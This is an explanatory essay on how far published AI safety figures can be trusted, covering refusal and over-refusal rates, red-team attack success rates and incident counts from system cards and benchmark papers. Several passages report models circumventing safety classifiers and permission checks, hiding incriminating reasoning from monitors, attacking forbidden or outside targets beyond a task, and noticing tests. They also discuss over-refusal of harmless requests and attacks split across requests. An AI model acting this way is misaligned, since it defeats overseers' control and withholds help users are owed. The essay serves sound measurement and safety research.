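# How far reported AI safety figures can be trusted: refusal rates, red-team success rates and incident counts

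## What do AI developers report about safety, and what makes such a figure valid?

Companies that build large AI models publish most of their safety figures in system cards. A system card is a document released with a model that reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Safeguards are protections around the model, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests. Developers often switch them off to test the model's own trained behaviour separately. A system card can run past 200 pages, so readers in a hurry tend to remember only a few percentages.

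Two system cards from September 2026 contain typical safety figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email. The 8.5% figure means that an attacker with 15 tries at one of these scenarios has, on average, about a one-in-twelve chance of succeeding at least once.

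Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, meaning that when Anthropic sent the model requests that break the company's rules, this share of its responses did not help with the harm. During use inside the company, monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

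Nearly every published safety figure is a rate of refusals or safe responses, an attack success rate, or an incident count. The oldest is the refusal rate, the share of a given set of requests that a model declines to fulfil. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and a developer can easily improve one of these rates while worsening the other. OpenAI now mostly reports a safe completion rate instead, which is the share of responses that a grader finds not to break the developer's safety policy, whether or not the model refused. Anthropic's harmless response rate is a near equivalent. Attack success rates come from red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. They give the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a grader judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. Incident counts record events in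 real or simulated use. For example, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of these figures depend on a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a refusal, a safe response or a successful attack. Papers often call the grader a judge.

The same measure can have several values for one model. The 94.67% is for Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's programming interface, while the rate on the consumer site claude.ai is 99.53%. The model's attack success rate for prompt injection is 1.0% on a fixed collection of attacks with 15 tries. It rises to 9.26% per attempt against an automated attacker that practised on the test scenarios, and to 56.87% per attempt against a stronger version of that attacker. These figures appear in the same document and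 can all be correct, but they make it hard to give a single attack success rate for Fable 5.1.

### From a concept to a number

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they have to measure concepts like democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed a shared standard for judging such measurements, and insisted on keeping arguments about measurement separate from arguments about what a concept means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), a group led from Microsoft Research, adapted this scheme to AI in *Position*. The scheme has four levels: a broad concept with all its rival meanings, a precise definition that picks out some of them, a test procedure, and the result.

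Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To measure it, researchers must choose which groups to include, decide which patterns of language count (comparing a group to animals, say), write instructions for the people who mark those patterns, and add up the marks. Each step can go wrong in a different way. A colleague might notice a fault in the definition, such as a list of patterns that omits common slurs, or an audit might find a fault in the procedure, such as a bug that drops one pattern from the sum.

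The same steps apply to Anthropic's 94.67%, starting with the concept of "safety". For a chatbot, this can cover whether it helps criminals, harms a user in distress, lies, leaks private data, or takes actions unasked. People disagree about borderline cases. Some consider advice on injecting a drug less dangerously to be harm prevention, while others consider it assistance with drug use, and testing can't settle that disagreement.

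Anthropic then narrows the concept, counting a response as harmless if it "did not facilitate the requested harm", with prompts drawn from 16 areas of its own usage policy. This improves on counting refusals alone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most studies of jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions) equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly doubt the two are the same. But Anthropic's definition still covers only one request at a time. In a separate exercise on cybersecurity, testers from the firm Trajectory Labs split attacks into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows individually. In four sessions they ended up with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. That may be right, but the definition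 would still miss harm spread across several requests.

Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single messages in seven languages, with production safeguards off and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation). The model scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from illegal substances. In one case it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but the grader marked them as failures for their procedural detail because Anthropic had set it to be strict. The grading rules therefore settled the old dispute about harm reduction, though few readers will look for the answer there. This made Anthropic's figure worse, so measurement problems don't always make a developer's figure look better.

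At the last level, the result, the most common problem is that people quote a figure without the conditions it was measured under. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate is 5.33% without the claude.ai system prompt and 0.47% with it. The larger figure matters to a business that builds on the bare interface and the smaller one to a consumer, but a headline such as "Claude Fable 5.1 is 99.5% harmless" omits that distinction. Comparing figures across documents is also risky. Anthropic notes that values for its earlier models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating the tests.

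Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, so nobody can tell exactly what the test measures. Their position paper contains no experiment showing that evaluations improve when people follow the framework. Separating the definition from the test is still useful. If the objection to the 94.67% is that the definition ignores harm spread over several requests, testing ten thousand more single prompts will not help. People who could never audit grading code can also debate a definition once it is written down.

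The four levels leave out the population from which the test cases come, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge. Statistics is more precise about this. The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity in the world that a reported figure estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues explain it with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so the target quantity is survival in that larger population. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the two figures would estimate different quantities, and recruiting more patients would not make them comparable.

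The 94.67% figure might estimate the share of rule-breaking requests arriving at Anthropic's interface that the model would handle harmlessly. If a fraction *w* of such requests falls into a given category, and the model handles a fraction *h* of that category harmlessly, that share is the sum of *w* × *h* over all categories. A test set replaces every *w* with whatever mix its builders chose. Anthropic reports the languages and the number of policy areas alongside the rate, but not how common each kind of request is in practice. Another possible target is the chance that a determined person never gets a harmful response, but single messages can't estimate that because determined people try again.

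OpenAI built the main test set for its safe completion rate from difficult real conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it explicitly warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rate is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it does not estimate how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer.

### Validity and reliability

Measurement validity is the extent to which a figure measures what people say it measures, while reliability is the extent to which repeating the measurement gives the same answer. The ± 0.73 points that Anthropic prints beside the 94.67% concerns reliability, because it shows how far the figure might move through chance. The margin would be just as narrow if the grader misjudged every response about drugs.

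An error that Anthropic disclosed in the same card shows that a figure can be reliable without being valid. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems under contract, had run prompt injection tests on recent Claude models with and without "thinking", the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Because a default setting had changed, the models were also thinking in the runs labelled "without thinking". Anyone who repeated those runs would have got much the same numbers, but the numbers measured attacks on models that were thinking. In the corrected results, attacks on Claude Opus 5 when it operates a computer screen succeed in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. For Claude Sonnet 5 in coding tasks, the difference is small and in the opposite direction.

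OpenAI reports 34 flags for Astra against 73 for its predecessor. If flags fall independently, chance would typically produce a gap of around ten between two equally well-behaved models, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be luck. It is less certain that the gap reflects better behaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and it also reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating material in it. Some of Astra's misbehaviour may therefore have gone unflagged. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Astra also did much better in tests of simulated office work that check for outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Its overall rate of bad outcomes in those tests was 3.4%, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

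Textbooks traditionally name several types of validity. Wallach and colleagues list seven and treat them as different sources of evidence about a single question. It is better to use the four most familiar ones this way too.

A measure has face validity if it looks reasonable. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this precise definition without error, but it obviously has nothing to do with safety. Real safety figures almost always have face validity, so having it is only weak evidence that a figure is valid.

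Content validity means that a measure covers the important parts of a concept and nothing outside it. Anthropic recently replaced its test for covert influence operations. The new version's sixteen scenarios include manipulation disguised as routine work, such as debugging code or sorting posts. A model could do well on a test of blatant propaganda requests and still help with these disguised ones.

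A figure has construct validity if it behaves as the concept it is meant to measure would lead us to expect. It should agree with other measures of the same concept and differ from measures of other concepts. Two tests of whether Astra respects the limits of an assignment gave different results. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of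 500.

Zero and 12% can't both be the rate at which Astra oversteps its limits. The two tests defined overstepping differently, and Wallach and colleagues note that in such cases it is hard to tell whether the definitions or the procedures explain the disagreement. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, is a further complication. In its written reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the institute's environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. OpenAI's zero comes from a test with two planted services, and OpenAI warns that it provides only limited evidence about other tasks.

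Criterion validity means agreement with an outside standard that people already accept, ideally the real outcome. Such standards are scarce in AI safety. Anthropic tested whether a version of its model without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range associated with a risk threshold. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had hit its ceiling and partly because Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knew whether real people would have changed their minds. The objection to simulated targets is valid, and it also applies to the company's tests of long conversations, in which another Claude model plays the harmful user, yet Anthropic presents those rates as ordinary results.

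### Error, choice and manipulation

A figure can mislead because of an honest error, a selective choice that the developer discloses, or deliberate manipulation. The mislabelled thinking runs appear to be an honest error, as does a faulty configuration in OpenAI's tests on health questions, which the company corrected nineteen days after publishing its card.

Developers often disclose choices about which results they report, and many of these choices have good reasons. Gray Swan builds its collection of prompt injections from public competitions, and models that were targets in a competition look worse afterwards because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore now reports results only for models that were not targets, which makes the comparison fairer but also removes some older models from the table. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly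 perfect scores on them, which also removed some very good results from its reports.

Deliberate manipulation would include running a test in ten configurations and publishing only the most favorable result, training the model on the test questions, or changing the grader after seeing the scores. None of the corrections and choices above is evidence of such manipulation.

Readers may be unable to tell these cases apart, though, because they see only the final table. They would need to know what the developer knew and when, which runs it discarded, and whether it set the grading rules before or after the results came in. Before the correction, a row labelled "without thinking" looked the same as it would have if someone had mislabelled it on purpose.

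The reason a test omits a topic also matters little when interpreting the result. Suppose a company reports 99% harmless responses on a test set with no questions about drugs. The company may have forgotten them, left them out and said so in a footnote, or cut them because the model did badly. In each case, the 99% provides no information about how the model answers questions about drugs. The footnote helps readers limit the claim to the topics tested, but the figure still covers only those topics.

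Motive matters more for predicting the company's next figure. Manipulation pushes figures in one direction, whereas honest mistakes could go either way. Even so, flattering mistakes probably survive longer, because a team has more reason to look for a bug after an alarming result than after a pleasant one.

### What published safety tests measure

A recent review gives some idea of how common these weaknesses are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers reuse to compare systems. They coded each benchmark by hand for which kinds of risk it can detect, how it turns risk into a number, and how it connects that number to the world.

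To classify the risks, they used a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. They classed 170 of the benchmarks (81%) as tests of familiar risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 test for new variants of a risk that researchers anticipate but do not yet fully understand. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues. Only two are designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen.

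Benchmarks are about as uniform in how they express risk. In 166 of them, or 79%, the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures. Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and a pass rate measures neither. For example, a crude insult and a usable recipe for poison each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

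To bring likelihood back in, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the base rate, which is how common that kind of request is in the population under study:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × base rate

Their example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates are similar, but in a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and about 14 involved hate or toxicity. The formula gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 requests and seven for hate or toxicity. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which would need to be demonstrated. It also ignores severity, so it can't show which of the two categories deserves more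 worry.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than exact, which makes sense because someone had to judge what was "familiar" in each case. Testing familiar risks is reasonable, since a developer that has fixed a weakness should keep checking that it stays fixed. But it is a mistake to read the result as a measure of safety in general.

The 210 benchmarks are also published, while much of the data in system cards comes from private test sets, so the percentages don't transfer directly. Some parts of the cards do better than the average benchmark. OpenAI grades its flags for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how widely they work, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Both companies' overall rates for ordinary harmful requests still use pass-or-fail scoring.

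## What does a refusal rate measure?

A refusal rate depends on which requests evaluators send and which responses they count as refusals. Changing either choice can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even if the model stays the same.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest method is to search responses for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but many responses fall between a refusal and an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example from GPT-5. In response to a prompt for technical details about setting off firework material from a distance, the model apologised and declined to give any figures, then pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. A phrase search would record this as a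 refusal, though someone planning a licensed display might find the response useful.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale for responses to biology requests: full help, partial help with warnings, indirect refusals (the model answers a different or narrower question), direct refusals, and non-responses (empty, cut off or off topic). Across the 19 models tested, direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of responses. Counting partial help and non-responses as well raises the figure to 47.3%.

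Even this paper uses more than one definition. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, its main results count direct and indirect refusals, and its supplement describes the main results as counting all three. This usually made little difference because non-responses were rare. But in a follow-up test, one of the grading models labelled many long technical answers as non-responses, so DeepSeek R1 without a system prompt had a refusal rate of 93.3% if non-responses were counted and 15.0% if they weren't.

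A refusal may also come from a safeguard outside the model. Weidener and colleagues accessed Anthropic's models through the company's public interface, and a filter on that interface produced the vast majority of the refusals in the follow-up test. Their figures for Claude therefore measure the model and its safeguards together.

A refusal rate is harder to interpret when a product passes blocked requests to a substitute model that answers them. Such a request counts as a refusal if the rate measures whether the first model declined, but not if it measures what users receive. A weaker substitute might also give a less useful or less dangerous answer, and a refusal rate wouldn't show either difference.

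### Which requests go into the denominator

A test made up only of harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, published in 2024, to detect over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. According to Weidener and colleagues, it was the first test dedicated to this problem, with 250 handwritten harmless requests worded like harmful ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused one that asked for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

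*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used both tests and two others on 21 older models whose weights anyone can download. It measured over-refusal on the harmless requests and, separately, a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response. A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, for instance by arguing against its premise, so the harmful compliance rate can be lower than the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse.

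On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe responses to 11.70% of harmful ones. A small Qwen model did far better on both, with 0.80% and 0.16%. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That is a bit strong, because with only 21 models the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. But Airavata's results do show that frequent refusals don't guarantee safe behaviour.

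An over-refusal rate also depends on the mix of topics in the harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average on the same test. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins, but 83.6% of requests to design enzymes from such proteins. The same models would have had a lower over-refusal rate on a test with a larger share of structure-prediction requests.

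The same model can have very different over-refusal rates on different tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics in Anthropic's tests, according to its system card, but 32.9% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench. Filters on the public interface may account for some of the gap. The requests were also very different, since Anthropic's covered its whole usage policy and those in RefusalBench all concerned proteins.

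### Combining the two error rates

An overall refusal rate counts refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it is not a safety score. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, A's overall refusal rate is 69.5% and B's is 46%, and most of the gap comes from harmless requests.

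Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful requests than such a test. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall refusal rate, even mix | 69.5% | 46% |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful requests not refused, out of 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 99,900 | 39,960 | 1,998 |
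| Overall refusal rate, 100,000 requests | 40.1% | 2.1% |
| Youden's J | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The last row is a measure from diagnostic medicine, where a test should catch the people who are ill without alarming the people who are well. For refusals:

J = harmful refusal rate − harmless refusal rate

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones gives 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59 for model A and 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for model B. A perfect model, which refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

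J is a clear improvement on the overall refusal rate, but it isn't enough to decide which model to deploy. A would refuse nine more harmful requests than B, but also 37,962 more harmless ones, or about 4,200 for each additional harmful request refused. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off if the nine requests were about how to pick a lock, but many people would if they were for help with a biological weapon and the model could really provide it. J is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for severity.

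J also builds in a trade-off that nobody chose between missed refusals and unnecessary ones. In this traffic, one percentage point of J corresponds to one harmful request or 999 harmless ones, so one missed refusal counts as much as 999 unnecessary ones. On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, the two errors count equally. Anyone who wants to weigh them differently needs both rates and the base rate, which can't be worked out from J alone.

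### The RefusalBench study

The biology study lets us compare how real models rank by refusal rate and by J. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple sets the same kind of protein-design task for three targets: a harmless human protein, a "borderline" protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" one from an organism or toxin under stricter control. "Dual-use" means that knowledge could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Because the task stays the same within a triple, a difference in refusals should mostly reflect how the system treats the target.

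In May 2026, each of 19 models received every prompt five times, with a short system prompt describing the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Three other models graded the responses by majority vote. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These are the results for seven of the models, counting direct and indirect refusals:

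| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
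| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 models on overall refusals and first on J. Kimi K2.6 ranked first on overall refusals, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dual-use ones, so its J is close to that of a model that refuses nothing.

A rise in the refusal rate between model versions can look like a safety improvement when the newer model is mostly refusing more harmless prompts. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 of the 141 prompts, and 21 of those concerned harmless human proteins.

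The study also found that, after adjusting for the task and the risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. In the most cautious analysis, the range is 5.7 to 78, which is wide because the analysis covers 18 models, only four of them from Anthropic. The study found no detectable difference between American and Asian companies, but it included too few models to rule one out.

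Yes-or-no scoring leaves out partial help, which some models often gave in response to dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help in 64.3% of its responses, so its refusal rate is 17% if partial help counts as help and 81% if it counts as refusal. Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly helped with at least 10%. They report that counting partial help as refusal barely changes the overall ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But on the dual-use prompts alone, it moves DeepSeek R1 from last place to eleventh.

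The study didn't assess the content of the partial answers, so nobody yet knows how dangerous they were. A partial answer could be a complete procedure with a disclaimer or a harmless change of subject. About a third of the partial answers from those nine models mentioned a safety concern, but a warning doesn't make instructions less usable.

The results warrant caution. All five authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write from their own experience of these refusals. A refusal can stop an entire automated research pipeline, so they have a plausible commercial reason to emphasise over-refusal. However, they published their main prompts, code and graded results, so a sceptic can check much of the work.

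The grading panel had no members from the companies in the original test, and its members mostly agreed. But a human expert reviewed only a sample of the 2% of cases that the study flagged because the graders disagreed, so errors the graders shared could have gone unnoticed.

Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. In the follow-up test, which used 36 of the prompts and five of the models, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate was 0% under three system prompts and 86.7% under a fourth that told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% throughout.

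I think the most serious difficulty is whether the models ought to refuse the "dual-use" prompts at all.

 

Weidener and colleagues describe their prompts as legitimate research requests, yet J counts every dual-use refusal as correct. In one triple, the dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. If models should answer such prompts, the Claude models' 100% refusal rate is over-refusal that raises their J. Gemini's 17.0% is a bad failure if models should refuse. Independent experts would need to judge each prompt to settle this, which the study leaves to future work.

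The study also includes 15 prompts that ask openly for something harmful, with no research justification, and that any well-behaved model should refuse. When these replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation, Grok 4.20 is still first, with a J of 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moves from eighth place to second as its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 8 of 75 attempts. Fifteen prompts are a small sample, but the large shifts show that a J value means little without a description of the requests counted as harmful.

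### When almost every response passes

A refusal test can also stop being informative once models become too good at it. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports harmless response rates of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single harmful requests in English. That gain of 1.49 percentage points cut the failure rate by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

Three months later, for the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic ran its tests in six languages. Opus 4.1 now scored 99.14%, although the model had not changed and its English score was still 98.76%. Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. Anthropic described the tests of both harmful and harmless requests as "nearing saturation", meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between good models. When only about 2 responses in 1,000 fail, a few badly written prompts or grading errors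 can account for a large share of the failures.

Models that saturate one test can still do badly on another. The Opus 4.5 card also covers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about deadly weapons, Opus 4.1 failed 22% of the time, despite scoring 99.14% on single requests, and Opus 4.5 failed 5% of the time. The margins of error are wide, at 8 and 4 points respectively, but the conversations could clearly reveal a difference between the models that the single requests could not.

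In February 2026, Anthropic added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, because the older measures were close to saturation. Harder tests let readers compare new models with each other again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The drop from 99.78% for Opus 4.5 to 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, doesn't show that Claude became less safe.

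### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has gone further and changed what it trains and measures. Yuan and colleagues explain the change with two wordings of the firework question. The information requested was the same, but one wording sounded like an engineering exercise and the other more like a plan. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second outright. It had learned to base its response on the apparent intention behind a request, which a user can disguise, and too little on the content of its own answer.

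Safe-completion training instead rewards the model according to its response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets a safety score of 0, so its overall score is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low because it is unhelpful. The best response to a risky request is often to give general information, or to decline and suggest something else. A minor violation lowers the score less than a serious one.

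Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

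This corrects two errors in the refusal rate, which counts evasive answers that reveal nothing dangerous as failures and responses that apologize and then supply the recipe as successes. However, the safety score that the paper reports is still a yes or no, unlike the graded score used in training, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Yuan and colleagues therefore report helpfulness separately, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal gets 1. Without such a figure, a safe completion rate can't distinguish a safe and helpful model from one that refuses everything, and neither can a refusal rate on harmful requests.

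Judging whether a response is harmful is also harder than spotting a refusal, which is usually visible in the text. Under OpenAI's newer policy on wrongdoing, the grader has to decide whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, a broad overview of well-known car theft methods is acceptable, but detailed guidance is not. To tell the two apart, the grader needs some idea of what a would-be thief already knows and which details are hard to find. In specialised fields, few people can judge this well. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two grading models gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different rates of harmful compliance.

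*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. A model adjusted this way could be considerably more useful and still have the same refusal rate.

### The case for publishing refusal rates anyway

Despite these problems, developers should keep reporting refusal rates, partly because outsiders can reproduce them comparatively easily. Weidener and colleagues compared a simple phrase search with their grading panel on 150 prompts, and the two agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.3% of cases. Outsiders can repeat that kind of count without access to a company's safety policy.

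Over-refusal is also a problem in itself, because someone whose harmless request is refused gets no help. A safe completion rate counts that refusal as a success. A table of safe completions would not show the jump in refusals between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, since refusing a question about a harmless protein is safe.

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse. OpenAI's policy still requires the model to decline when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information itself would be acceptable. On the 15 openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts. A rate that low is a good reason to read the responses, because the rate alone doesn't show how much useful help they contained.

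## When can red-team success rates be compared?

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. It changes with what attackers know, how many tries they get and whether they can learn from their failures. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often don't account for these differences, and so don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better.

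A meaningful comparison of red-team success rates has to meet two conditions. First, the quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable, meaning that a difference between them would bear on the question someone is asking. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of the quantity it is meant to measure.

### What counts as success, and at what

Chouldechova and colleagues define the target quantity using a threat model, a term from computer security for a description of the attacker a defender has in mind. It specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and the conditions they work under, such as their knowledge of the system and the number of tries. The target quantity is the chance that an attacker with a goal from that mix succeeds under those conditions.

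Many published studies don't give enough information to fill in this description. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous, and that researchers often left the calculation out of their released code.

One of their case studies concerns the requests used to test models. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 requests that were supposed to break developers' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of these requests were counted as successful attacks, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. With rates this high, either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

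Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Two were clearly fine and seven were borderline, often because the request asked whether the model could do something forbidden without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities, but answering a request that doesn't break the policy isn't a successful attack.

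Comparing success rates between kinds of harm has a related problem, since nobody adjusts the requests to be equally difficult. A model may have a higher attack success rate for hate speech than for adult content just because one set of requests was subtler. The comparison makes sense if both sets reflect what users send, because it then shows which kind of failure is more common in use. For example, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks, and comparing two models on its cybersecurity attacks is more reliable than comparing one model's results for cybersecurity and violence.

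Grading errors can also make a comparison invalid. If a grader makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on the other's, two equally safe systems can have different reported success rates.

### What repeated attempts do

In jailbreaking studies, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that the attacker reached, although the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

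Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently has a 1% chance of achieving a goal, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 9.6% with 10 tries, 63.4% with 100 and 98.1% with 392. So a researcher can greatly raise a goal-level success rate by trying more often, without improving the attack.

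The formula applies to one goal at a time, and goals can differ a lot. The table shows three imaginary models that each fail in 1% of individual attempts on average.

| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance per try | One goal in 10 has a 10% chance per try, the rest have none | One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
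| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A persistent attacker would reach almost every goal against the first model but only one in a hundred against the last. Neither the average success rate per attempt nor a test that allows only one try would distinguish these models.

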